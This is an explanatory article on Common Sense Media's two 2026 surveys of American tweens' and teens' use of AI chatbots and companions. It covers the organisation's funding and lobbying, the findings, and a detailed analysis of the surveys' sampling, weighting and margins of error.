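# AI Chatbot Use by American 9- to 12-Year-Olds: The 2026 Common Sense Media Census

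## The survey, its publisher and its terms

On 27 October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, published a national survey of children's screen habits. Almost half of the 9- to 12-year-olds surveyed had used an AI chatbot or AI companion at least once. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, and a companion is a chatbot that serves as a friend or confidant. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Supreet Mann, the organisation's director of research, contrasted the children's use with this age limit at the top of the announcement, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

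The finding counts every child who has ever used an AI chatbot, so a child who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as one who uses it every afternoon. Only about a quarter of the age group used AI every week.

### Common Sense Media and its institute

Parents know Common Sense Media mainly for its age ratings and reviews, but it also supplies teaching materials to schools and surveys children and parents. NPR's story on the survey, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Rhitu Chatterjee, 2026), calls it an "online safety advocacy group", which describes one part of its work. James P. Steyer founded the organization and is still its chief executive. By its own count, its ratings, research and resources reach more than 150 million users.

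Common Sense Media's advocacy includes lobbying. In California, an interest group can "sponsor" a bill by proposing or helping to shape the text and then working with the legislator who carries it. Two bills that Common Sense Media sponsored reached Governor Gavin Newsom in the autumn of 2025. Newsom signed one, which requires warning labels on social media platforms. Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) celebrated the signing. He vetoed the other, Assembly Bill 1064, which would have made companies show that their companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a costly pressure campaign by the industry. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) calls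 AI companionship unsafe for anyone under 18.

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, its AI branch, on 5 May 2026 and compared its task to crash-testing cars (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute is to write safety standards for AI products that children use, test the products and publish the results. It also researches how young people use AI. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, chairs its board of advisers.

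Common Sense Media takes donations from the public and money from foundations and wealthy donors. Six such backers paid for its other 2026 survey of children and AI, as Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) acknowledges:

- the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation
- the Bezos Family Foundation
- Craig Newmark Philanthropies
- Jennifer Caldwell and John H. N. Fisher
- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation
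- the Siegel Family Endowment

No AI company is on that list. The Youth AI Safety Institute, however, names three "industry-related" funders: Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the company behind ChatGPT; and the social media company Pinterest. Its philanthropic donors include the Walton Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation, which is on both lists. CNN put the institute's starting budget at $20 million a year.

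The institute acknowledges that it takes money from companies whose products it grades, but says it alone controls its standards, research and published results. Its conflict-of-interest policy also bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the advisory board.

The grades give limited evidence on whether funders receive milder ratings. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, listed grades of "high risk" for ChatGPT, "moderate risk" for Claude and "unacceptable risk" for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute also gave the AI features of Google Search "unacceptable risk", the worst grade. Neither xAI nor Google is a listed funder, but Common Sense Media has also given the worst grade to teenagers' use of chatbots like ChatGPT, a funder's main product, for mental health support. Claude's milder grade dates from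 March 2026, before the institute and its funding became public, and it is hard to draw a conclusion from it either way.

### Dealings with AI companies

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI is older than the institute. On 29 January 2024 Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership, which Steyer and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented together on stage. The two organisations planned to write AI guidelines and educational materials for parents, teachers and young people. They also planned to use Common Sense Media's ratings to select family-friendly "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers in an online store. The first milestone was a free training course for schoolteachers on Common Sense Media's website.

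OpenAI and Common Sense Media clashed over regulation despite their partnership. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, lobbyists for OpenAI and other large technology interests worked during the 2025 session against the companion-chatbot bill that Newsom later vetoed. Both sides then prepared rival ballot measures, each with a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would win, according to the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026). OpenAI's proposal largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have added new bans on the AI systems that children could use.

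On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required companies to establish or estimate users' ages (known as age assurance), give parents controls over their children's use, and submit to independent safety audits. It would also have barred chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children.

Other child-safety and consumer groups objected to the measure. A coalition argued in a letter to California legislators, published by Common Cause (2026), that it would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in state law. Critics also wanted the matter to go through the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

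Senate Bill 1119 kept much of the abandoned ballot measure's content and built on its framework. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, tied it to the company's earlier work on the ballot proposal. CalMatters reported that Newsom signed a chatbot law in September 2026 with OpenAI's backing. Its provisions include time limits for minors.

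Common Sense Media campaigns for age checks, and a headline from the October survey about under-13s using products with a minimum age of 13 helps that campaign. Mann concluded in the announcement that "age gating doesn't appear to be working among the general population." Money from chatbot makers, if it had any influence, would presumably have the opposite effect and favour a milder account. Both interests are reasons to consider the percentages separately from the commentary, though neither is a reason to think the percentages are wrong. Readers can separate the two because Common Sense Media (2026) posted the full questionnaire next to the report.

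### Two censuses in one year

Common Sense Media uses "census" to mean a sample survey, not a count of everyone. It questions about a thousand young people and uses their answers to estimate what is true of the tens of millions in the country. For one of Common Sense Media's 2026 surveys, the polling firm SSRS (2026) reached children through parents who already belonged to its survey panel. Statisticians then weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. "Almost half" is therefore an estimate with a margin of error.

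"Census" here refers to a series of surveys. Common Sense Media's *Media Use Patterns Among Tweens and Teens* (2019) covered more than 1,600 children and tracked changes since 2015. The October 2026 edition came out five years after the previous one.

In 2026, Common Sense Media published two censuses within five months. They are easy to confuse because both cover the same ages and their samples are almost the same size.

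| | June census | October census |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *The Common Sense Media Census: AI Use by Tweens and Teens, 2026* | *The 2026 Common Sense Media Census: Tech and Media Use by Tweens and Teens* |
| Published | 8 June 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
| Children surveyed | 1,204 | 1,211 |
| Ages | 9 to 17 | 9 to 17 |
| Subject | AI of every kind, for any purpose, including schoolwork | Screen media in free time, with AI as one medium among several |
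| Place in a series | First of a planned yearly series on AI | Latest in the general media series, and the first to measure AI |

The most important difference between the two censuses is their subject. The June census covered AI. SSRS surveyed children for it between 18 and 26 March 2026, after showing them a broad definition of AI that included chatbots, the AI summaries above search results, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants. The October census covered young people's free-time use of television, online video, games, social media and, for the first time, AI tools such as chatbots and companions.

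The June report and the October census are easy to confuse, and the institute helped release both. In July 2026 the online safety organisation ConnectSafely published an article on the June results. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) moved the year to the front of the June report's title, where the October census has it. The institute cites the June data on its website under a third name, "A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI".

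Confusing the June and October censuses would suggest a false trend. In the June census, 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI of some kind; in the October census, 65% had used it in their free time. Anyone who read these as the same measure would conclude that AI use had dropped by a quarter between the two reports. The same mistake is possible with chatbot use at ages 9 to 12, which was 58% in the June census and "almost half" in the October census.

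### Tween, chatbot and companion

"Tween" is a blend of "between" and "teen". In both 2026 censuses, tweens are children aged 9 to 12 and teens are 13 to 17. In Common Sense Media's earlier censuses, tweens were 8 to 12 and teens were 13 to 18. This small change can make comparisons misleading. Most kinds of media use rise with age, so dropping the 8-year-olds raises the tween average even if no child's behaviour has changed.

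An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that people can converse with. A child can ask why the moon changes shape, get an answer in sentences, and then ask for a simpler one. Common Sense Media's June census puts the AI-written summaries above Google's search results in a separate category. That distinction is harder for a child to make than for a survey designer, especially because Google uses similar technology for both.

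An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, or that a firm designs for that purpose. On Character.AI, a user talks with an invented character, and the exchange can continue for weeks. Replika and Nomi are similar, and let users shape the character's personality and often its appearance. California law has defined the term since 2025 as an AI system that gives humanlike responses in natural language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters and stand-alone voice devices.

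That definition does not require a firm to market its product as a friend, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companions too. It reasoned that many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and tend to agree with the user. A child who asks for help with fractions can then describe a quarrel with a classmate in the same chat and get a sympathetic reply that draws on what the child said earlier. Altman has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend", and one young person in the June census wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend."

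"Companion" therefore describes how a chatbot is used as much as what kind of product it is, and estimates of how many young people use one vary. In January 2026 Common Sense Media said that nearly three in four teens had used companion chatbots. The Assembly committee cited a figure of roughly half, from a report by Minnesota's attorney general. Some of the gap is probably due to differences in what each source counted as a companion and as use.

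The October finding combines the two terms, which avoids the problem. The "almost half" who have used "an AI chatbot or companion" would include both a 9-year-old who once asked ChatGPT for a joke and a 12-year-old who confides in a Character.AI character every night, so the figure doesn't measure how many tweens treat a chatbot as a friend.

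## What the October survey found

The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 36% of 9-year-olds, the youngest children in the October census, had used an AI chatbot or companion, compared with 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. Of all 1,211 children surveyed, 65% had used AI in their free time at least once. Among teens, the share was 77%.

| | Tweens (9 to 12) | Teens (13 to 17) |
|---|---|---|
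| Had ever used AI in their free time | "Almost half" | 77% |
| Used AI at least weekly | 26% | 47% |
| Time with AI, among those who used it the day before | About 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| Enjoyed AI "a lot", among users | 15% | 11% |
| Named YouTube as the one platform they couldn't live without | 66% | 32% |
| Daily screen media for entertainment | About 5 hours | About 8 hours |

Chatbot use rose with age, by 19 percentage points between ages 9 and 11 and by 18 points between ages 11 and 13. Supreet Mann of Common Sense Media compared the pattern to that of social media.

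Mann also wrote that AI use "starts as early as 9", but the survey included nobody younger. More than a third of the 9-year-olds had tried a chatbot, and some of them had probably done so at 8 or earlier. The census reports the share of children at each age who had tried a chatbot, not the age at which they first did.

The survey also questioned different children at each age rather than following the same children as they grew up. NPR reported that nearly three-quarters of children have used chatbots "by the time" they are 13, which is true of the current 13-year-olds. They were about 9 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the current 9-year-olds were about 5. Chatbots have been available to the younger group from an earlier age, so more than 73% of them may have used one by 13. Their figure cannot fall below 36%, because a child who has used a chatbot once will always count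 as having used one.

### The exact figure for tweens

Mann wrote "nearly half" and "almost half" for tweens and gave no percentage. The other results allow an estimate. Ages 9 to 12 make up four of the nine years of age in the survey. If each year of age has equal weight, tweens are four-ninths of the sample and teens are five-ninths. The overall figure of 65% is then an average of the two groups, where T is the percentage of tweens who have used AI:

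65 = (4/9 × T) + (5/9 × 77)

This gives T = 50. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the overall figure could be anything from 64.5% to 65.5% and the figure for teens anything from 76.5% to 77.5%, which puts T between about 48% and 52%. T also depends little on the assumed weights. If tweens were 42% of the sample instead of 44%, T would be about 48%.

The figures for single ages give nearly the same result. If use at 10 is midway between the figures for 9 and 11, at 45.5%, and use at 12 is midway between those for 11 and 13, at 64%, the average for ages 9 to 12 is 50%. "Almost half" therefore fits the other results, and the true survey figure is probably 48% or 49%, before allowing for the margin of error.

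Some of Common Sense Media's other wording is less precise. In the headline of its press release, which Targeted News Service reposted, the organization wrote that half of "tweens and teens" use social media and chatbots "built for older users". For AI, that figure is correct only for tweens. The figure for tweens and teens together is 65%, and teens are old enough to use a product with a minimum age of 13. Mann's article also gives two figures for teens, 77% in one paragraph and "nearly three-quarters" in another. The second may be a mistake, since 73% was the result for 13-year-olds.

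A change of tense matters more. Mann wrote that 65% "have ever used AI in their free time", while Common Sense Media summarised the same result as 65% of young people who "use AI in their free time". A child who tried ChatGPT only once, last year, is covered by Mann's wording but not by the summary.

### How often and for how long

About a quarter of tweens (26%) and nearly half of teens (47%) used AI at least weekly. If half of all tweens had ever used AI, about half of those who had tried it were weekly users, compared with about three in five teens who had tried it. Roughly a quarter of all tweens had tried AI but either used it less than weekly or had stopped.

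Tweens and teens who had used AI the day before the survey both reported spending an average of about an hour with it that day. This average excludes children who had not used AI that day, so it does not show how much time the typical 10-year-old spends with a chatbot each day.

An average over all children would be much lower. If every weekly user had used AI on the day before the survey and nobody else had, the average would be about 16 minutes for tweens (26% of 60) and 28 minutes for teens (47% of 60). Many weekly users would have skipped that day, so the real averages are probably well below this.

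The hour also doesn't describe a typical AI user. A child who uses a chatbot every day is seven times as likely to have used one on the day before the survey as a child who uses one once a week, so frequent users are overrepresented among the children who reported a time. If frequent users also have longer sessions, the hour is too high for users in general.

Tweens and teens who use AI on a given day spend about the same time on it. Mann took this to suggest that "once kids start using AI, age doesn't change much" about how long they use it, but the data support that only for a single day's use. Teens were nearly twice as likely as tweens to be weekly users, so age probably makes a considerable difference to how much time children spend with AI over a month.

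### Use and enjoyment

Only 15% of tween users and 11% of teen users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Common Sense Media compared these figures with the 65% of all young people who had used AI, and reported that AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any medium in the census.

The 65% is a share of all children, while the 15% and 11% are shares of AI users only. If half of tweens have used AI and 15% of those enjoy it a lot, then about 7.5% of all tweens enjoy it a lot. The same calculation for teens (11% of 77%) gives about 8.5%. Tween users were slightly more likely than teen users to enjoy it a lot, but the shares of all tweens and all teens who do are about equal.

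Comparing a share of all children with a share of users can also distort a ranking of media. Suppose 95% of children use a medium and 40% of its users enjoy it a lot. Its gap under the published method would be 55 points. AI's gap is about 53 points, since enjoyment among all its users works out at roughly 12%. The imaginary medium would have the wider gap even though its users were more than three times as likely to enjoy it a lot. A medium that nearly everyone uses starts with a large gap on this measure. AI probably has fewer users than television or online video, so its gap must be the widest mainly because of low enjoyment. The share of users who enjoy each medium is the simplest figure to compare.

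"A lot" is also a high bar that excludes children who like ChatGPT only moderately.

Mann offered two explanations for the low enjoyment. One is that children treat AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, and few people love a tool. Teens' habits fit this fairly well. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that more than half of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots to find information and to do schoolwork, while 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too many and to comment on her essays.

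The tool explanation has two problems. The October census was about free time, so at least some of the use it recorded was presumably not schoolwork, although children may well consider homework done at home part of their free time. Many young people also use chatbots for more than tasks. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR reported that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. That is much higher than Pew's 12%, but the JED question covered far more than emotional support.

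However, low enjoyment does not show that children use AI only as a tool, because a child who turns to a chatbot when unhappy might also report low enjoyment. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was looking for reassurance, and he might well give the experience a low score for enjoyment.

Mann's other explanation is that teens use AI but have mixed feelings about it, so they don't rate it as a positive experience. This also has some support. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teens reported using AI for schoolwork, although students knew it could harm their learning. The Center for Digital Thriving's *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (2026), which covers ages 14 to 22, lists possible worries about lost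 jobs, stolen intellectual property, misinformation and privacy. Cobb's *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha* (2026), an account of a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that opinions of AI also get worse with age.

Chance could easily produce the drop from 15% of tween users to 11% of teen users, because the sample contains only about 270 tween users and 520 teen users. The drop would also fit worsening opinions.

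Ambivalence is a weak explanation for tweens' lack of enthusiasm. Mann proposed it for teens, and most of the evidence for it comes from teens and young adults. A 9-year-old is unlikely to dislike ChatGPT because of its effect on intellectual property. Yet tween users were almost as unenthusiastic as teen users, so something else must explain most of their answers.

Casual use may be part of the explanation. If "users" in the enjoyment results means everyone who has ever used AI, about half of the tween users use it less than once a week, and a child who tried a chatbot and lost interest has little reason to answer "a lot". Comparing the answers of weekly and occasional users would test this. Comparing children who use AI for fun with those who use it for homework would test the tool explanation. For now, the tool explanation has the better evidence for teens, but neither of Mann's explanations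 has much evidence for tweens.

### ChatGPT and YouTube

Common Sense Media also had each child pick the single platform that they would find it hardest to do without. YouTube was the choice of 66% of tweens and 32% of teens. ChatGPT did better than any other chatbot, but just 4% of the children picked it. Tweens made up four-ninths of the sample, so about 47% of all the children chose YouTube.

YouTube's lead is unsurprising. Cobb reported that it was also the top platform for storytelling among young people in the UCLA study. The question also favoured YouTube. About a third of the children had never used AI in their free time, so they were unlikely to choose a chatbot. Each child could give only one answer, so a child who would miss both YouTube and ChatGPT, but YouTube slightly more, added nothing to ChatGPT's total.

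Common Sense Media's June census asked about attachment differently and got a less reassuring result. Gallagher reported that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of those who used AI daily, would find it hard to go without. Laura Zimmermann, who directs the institute's research on young people and AI, treated such answers as a warning, as the title of Zimmermann's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* indicates. Both results can be true, because a child can find ChatGPT hard to give up without ranking it first. The October question compared ChatGPT with every other platform, and almost any product would do badly against YouTube. The June question was about AI alone and was put only to people who use it.

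The June result is a better guide than the October result to whether some children depend on AI. The October result shows that very few children make a chatbot the main part of their media use.

### AI beside phones, video and total screen time

A typical tween spends about five hours a day on screen media for entertainment, and a typical teen spends about eight. More than four in ten teens spend ten hours or more. Television and video, including short clips, account for the largest share of screen time in both age groups. On a given day, more children watch short videos than do any other activity in the census, according to Common Sense Media.

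AI accounts for a small part of these totals. Even the generous estimate of 16 minutes a day for tweens is about 5% of their five hours, and 28 minutes is about 6% of a teen's eight hours. Teens spend almost two hours a day on feeds designed for continuous scrolling, according to the press release that Targeted News Service reposted. By Common Sense Media's figures, children spend far more time on video than on chatbots.

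Smartphone ownership rises over the same ages as AI use. The share of children with their own smartphone nearly doubles between 9 and 10 and passes half at 11, which Common Sense Media suggested may be connected with starting middle school. Nearly all 17-year-olds have one. Pew Research Center (2025) got similar results from parents: 29% of those with a child aged 8 to 10 said the child had a smartphone, compared with roughly six in ten of those with an 11- or 12-year-old.

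Children can use chatbots without owning a phone, though owning one makes it easier. Fewer than half of 10-year-olds had their own phone, nearly twice the share of 9-year-olds, so no more than about a quarter of 9-year-olds had one. Since 36% of 9-year-olds had used AI, some must have used it on a tablet, a computer or somebody else's phone. Taking away or delaying the phone would not keep every 9-year-old away from chatbots.

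Common Sense Media found that phone ownership was fairly even across income levels but computer access was not. Pew found that children's smartphone ownership varied with household income. The two findings may be compatible, because Pew's survey covered children 12 and under, while the October census includes older teens, nearly all of whom have a phone whatever their parents earn.

### Comparison with the 2021 census

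The previous general media census covered 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it has no figure for chatbot use. Total screen time can be compared, but the change in age groups distorts the comparison. Rideout, Peebles and colleagues (2022) surveyed 8- to 18-year-olds in *Common Sense census*, whereas the 2026 sample was aged 9 to 17.

The share of tweens who have used an AI chatbot depends on whether 8-year-olds are included. If use at age 8 were nine points lower than at age 9, in line with the rise at later ages, 27% of 8-year-olds would have used a chatbot. Including them would lower the tween figure from about 50% to about 45%.

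The change in age ranges also makes it hard to compare screen time across the surveys. Common Sense Media's *The Common Sense Census* (2019) found that 8- to 12-year-olds averaged 4 hours 44 minutes a day and teens 7 hours 22 minutes, outside school and homework. The 2026 averages of five and eight hours look like increases. But teens in 2026 averaged three hours more than tweens and were about four and a half years older, so screen time rises by roughly 40 minutes with each year of age. Dropping the 8-year-olds makes the average tween half a year older, which would add about 20 minutes, more than the whole apparent increase for tweens since 2019. Dropping the 18-year-olds probably has the opposite effect on teens. If screen time keeps rising through the late teens, it lowers their average and makes any real increase look smaller.

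The pandemic also makes 2021 an unusual starting point. In his opening letter to *The Common Sense Census* (2022), Common Sense Media founder James P. Steyer marked two years of COVID-19 and described its effects on education and mental health. A fall in screen time since 2021 could simply mean children had returned to their usual routines.

Common Sense Media could fix the age mismatch by recalculating the 2021 results for 9- to 12-year-olds and 13- to 17-year-olds, since the 2021 sample includes every age in the new one.

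## How the surveys were done and how precise they are

SSRS reached the children in the June census through their parents, so the survey's quality depends partly on how SSRS found the parents.

### Recruiting parents and children

The SSRS Opinion Panel is a standing group of American adults who have agreed to take surveys. SSRS recruits them by drawing home addresses at random from a US Postal Service list and inviting one adult at each, and by dialing prepaid mobile numbers at random. Statisticians call this a probability-based panel because SSRS can estimate each person's chance of selection. Nobody can work out those chances for a website where anyone can sign up to take paid surveys. Such a site also probably attracts too many people who spend a lot of time online, which would be a serious fault in a survey of chatbot use.

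According to Common Sense Media's June report, SSRS emailed panel members who had a child aged 9 to 17 at home, and each parent decided whether to let the child take part. SSRS told parents with more than one child in the age range to choose the one with the most recent birthday. This works almost as well as choosing at random, since a child's birthday is unrelated to an interest in computers. However, SSRS relied on parents to follow the rule, and some may have given the survey to whichever child was willing. The child could start the survey right away or come back to it later. SSRS paid both the parent and the child.

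Common Sense Media wrote the questions with another polling firm, Echelon Insights. SSRS tested them in online interviews with six young people, whom it found through friends and families, and then clarified some of the wording. Six interviews could not cover every age from 9 to 17, so this was a limited test of a questionnaire meant for both fourth graders and high school seniors.

Children answered the final version online, in English or Spanish, and half of them finished in about seven minutes or less. A short survey is easier for a 9-year-old to sit through, but it leaves little room to ask what a child meant by an answer. SSRS threw out ten completed surveys, two because the child had rushed and eight because the parent had not given the child's age or sex.

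### Weighting

The people surveyed differed from the national population. Children aged 9 to 11 made up about 40% of the raw June sample but only a third of the population aged 9 to 17. Mothers were 73% of the participating parents, compared with a little over half of parents nationally. About 66% of the parents were online "almost constantly", against a target of about 53%. Fewer than 4% had not finished high school, compared with roughly 10% nationally.

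SSRS corrected for these differences by weighting the answers, starting with each child's chance of selection. A child with two siblings in the age range had a third of an only child's chance of being selected, so their answers counted three times as much.

SSRS then adjusted the weights by raking, which matches the sample to the population on one characteristic at a time. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so SSRS repeated the cycle until all the characteristics matched closely. These included the child's age, sex, race or ethnicity, region and type of school, and the parent's education, home ownership and internet use. Most of the population targets came from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Finally, SSRS capped the most extreme weights so that no single child could affect the results much.

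Weighting hardly changed the main results. Of the 1,204 children in the June census, 823 had used a chatbot, which is 68% before weighting and 67% in the published figure. The share who had used AI of any kind was 86% both before and after. Faults in the raw sample may have cancelled out, because the extra young children would lower the figure for chatbot use, while the extra parents who were always online would probably raise it. Weighting could have changed the tween figure more than the overall one.

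### What is known about the October survey

The children in the October census answered the survey between 29 April and 11 May 2026, according to a short EconoTimes news report, *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). EconoTimes also gave an exact figure of 49% for tweens who had ever used a chatbot or companion, which fits the estimate of 48% or 49% from the other published results.

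Common Sense Media named no polling firm or panel and gave no margin of error in the announcement or on the report's web page. It called the sample "nationally representative", but pollsters use that phrase for weighted samples of volunteers as well as for probability-based panels. SSRS is a reasonable guess for the firm, but NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed the teenagers for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) that same spring.

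The margins of error below for the October census are estimates. They are based on the October percentages and total sample size, and on the design effect (a measure of the precision lost to weighting) from the June census. The formula also assumes that the October survey used a probability-based panel, and it would be much less justified if the children came from a volunteer sample.

### Calculating the margin of error

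A survey of 1,204 children will differ a little from a survey of another 1,204, even if SSRS does everything the same way. The margin of error is the usual measure of this kind of chance:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × design effect / n)

Here p is the share of children who gave a particular answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of children. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If SSRS repeated the survey many times with new samples, and chance were the only source of error, about 95% of the results would be within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually publish that maximum for the whole sample.

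The design effect is in the formula because weighting has a cost. If some children count three times as much as others, a few unusual children with large weights can move the result. SSRS calculated the design effect from the weights, w:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Suppose half the children have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3. The average of the squared weights is 5 and the square of the average weight is 4, so the design effect is 5/4, or 1.25. A sample of 100 such children is about as precise as a sample of 80 children with equal weights.

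The design effect in the June census was 1.77, so its 1,204 children gave about as much precision as 680 equally weighted ones. For a result of 50%, the formula gives:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 1.77 / 1,204) = 0.038

That is 3.8 percentage points, the margin that SSRS published. Without the design effect it would be 2.8 points.

### Margins for the October figures

If each year of age made up a ninth of the October sample, there were about 538 tweens and 135 children of each age. With June's design effect, the margins are:

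| Group | Had used AI | Children (estimated, except the total) | Estimated margin | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 9 to 17 | 65% | 1,211 | ±3.6 points | 61% to 69% |
| Tweens, 9 to 12 | 49% | 538 | ±5.6 points | 43% to 55% |
| Age 9 | 36% | 135 | ±10.8 points | 25% to 47% |
| Age 11 | 55% | 135 | ±11.2 points | 44% to 66% |
| Age 13 | 73% | 135 | ±10.0 points | 63% to 83% |

"Almost half" is a fair description of the tween result, but a true figure slightly above half would fit the data about as well. The finding that more than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot is much less precise. It is based on about 50 children who answered yes, and the true share could be as low as a quarter or nearly as high as a half.

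The tween margin of error would change little if the design effect were borrowed from another survey. In NORC's *Spotlight on Health* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teens had a margin of ±4.3 points, which implies a design effect of about 2. Pew Research Center reported ±3.3 points for 1,458 teens, which implies about 1.65. Using those values instead of 1.77 would put the tween margin between 5.4 and 6 points.

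The number of 9-year-olds in the October sample is also uncertain. If that sample had as many additional young children as the June one, it would include about 160 9-year-olds, and the margin of error for that age group would be just under 10 percentage points.

### Which differences are larger than chance

The ranges for ages 9 and 11 overlap slightly, which might suggest that the two ages could be the same. That would be the wrong conclusion. For both results to be at the overlapping ends of their ranges, chance would have had to push the 9-year-olds' figure well down and the 11-year-olds' figure well up in the same survey. To find the margin for a difference between two separate groups, statisticians square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

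√(10.8² + 11.2²) = 15.6

The 19-point gap between ages 9 and 11 is larger than chance would normally produce, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 points. This result doesn't depend much on the borrowed design effect, which would have to be above 2.6 for the margin of error to reach 19 points. The 18-point rise from age 11 to 13 is also larger than chance would normally produce, with a margin of about 15 points.

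The sample is too small to reliably measure how use changes from one year of age to the next. Use rose by an average of 9 or 10 points a year between ages 9 and 13, well within the margin of error for a difference between two single ages. A chart of the results by year of age could easily show a flat stretch or a jump at 10 or 12 that would disappear in another sample. For a 9.5-point difference to exceed the margin, a survey would need about 370 children of each age, or more than 3,300 in all.

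The same method can test the gap between the two censuses. The tween figure for chatbot use was 58% in June and 49% in October, a difference of 9 points with an estimated margin of error of about 8. The difference barely exceeds the margin, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it but could still account for part of it. The dates cannot explain the drop, because the October survey took place about six weeks after the June one and the share of children who have ever used a chatbot should rise over time. The two surveys also used different questions, which probably matters more. For all ages together, the figures were 67% and 65%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

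Some of the October results depend on very few children. EconoTimes reported that 18% of the tweens who had tried a chatbot or companion used one on the day in question, which is roughly 48 of about 264 children. The finding that tweens spend about an hour with AI on days when they use it comes from this group. For an answer given by half of them, the margin of error would be about ±19 points. The Youth AI Safety Institute's claim that age makes little difference to time spent therefore has weak support, because the tween average could be well above or below the teen average without the survey detecting it.

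### Who did not take part

The formula accounts only for chance, not for any bias from missing the great majority of families, who never answered. Common Sense Media gave a cumulative response rate of 4.01% for the June census. This rate combines the share of people who answered the original recruitment survey, the share of those who joined the panel, and the response to this survey.

A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. The error depends on how different the missing families are:

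error = share who did not respond × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

If 49% of the children in responding families had used a chatbot, compared with 44% in the other 96% of families, the survey's figure would be 4.8 points too high (0.96 × 5). If both groups had used chatbots at the same rate, this error would be zero, even with a response rate of 4%. Weighting removes only the part of the difference that comes from characteristics such as parents' education, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not reduce the rest.

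SSRS invited 1,421 children to take the survey, and 1,204 (85%) completed it. Far more families dropped out earlier. SSRS rejected 285 panel members as ineligible and said they were 6% of those invited, which implies that it invited about 4,750. Only about three in ten invitations to parents led to an invitation to a child. Some parents refused, and others probably never opened the email. Parents also had little time to respond, because the fieldwork lasted nine days and SSRS sent its reminder on the last day.

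Parents who join a panel and answer an online survey within days are probably more comfortable with technology than other parents, and their children may have more access to chatbots, which would make the tween figure too high. Weighting by parents' internet use should correct some of this bias. It cannot correct for family rules, because SSRS did not weight on them and no government survey provides a national figure to weight to for how many parents forbid ChatGPT. Parents who forbid it may see no point in a survey about AI, which would also push the tween figure up. But parents who worry about AI might be especially keen for their child to take part, which would push it down. If parents knew the subject before they consented, both of these effects should be weaker in the October census, which covered all screen media.

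### Answering with a parent nearby

SSRS sent the survey link to the parent, who answered some questions before the child took over. Many of the younger children must have used a parent's phone or computer, and some probably had the parent beside them, though Common Sense Media did not report how many. A parent can help a 9-year-old with a difficult word, but a child who has used ChatGPT against the rules has good reason to answer "no" while a parent is watching.

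This would make the tween figure too low, probably more so than the teen figure, because teens are more likely to answer alone and are allowed to use the products. The June results show that some children hold back on sensitive questions. Of those who said a chatbot had shown them something unsuitable, 14% preferred not to say whether they had told a trusted adult.

Weighting cannot correct false answers. If every 10-year-old who has broken a rule says "no", counting 10-year-olds more heavily just gives those false answers more weight. Researchers could test whether a parent's presence affects the answers by asking if a parent was in the room and comparing the two groups, or by giving some children the survey at school.

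### Children's memory and understanding

SSRS listed "reporting inaccuracy" as a possible source of error but did not estimate its size. It did not check answers to the June census against records from children's devices or accounts.

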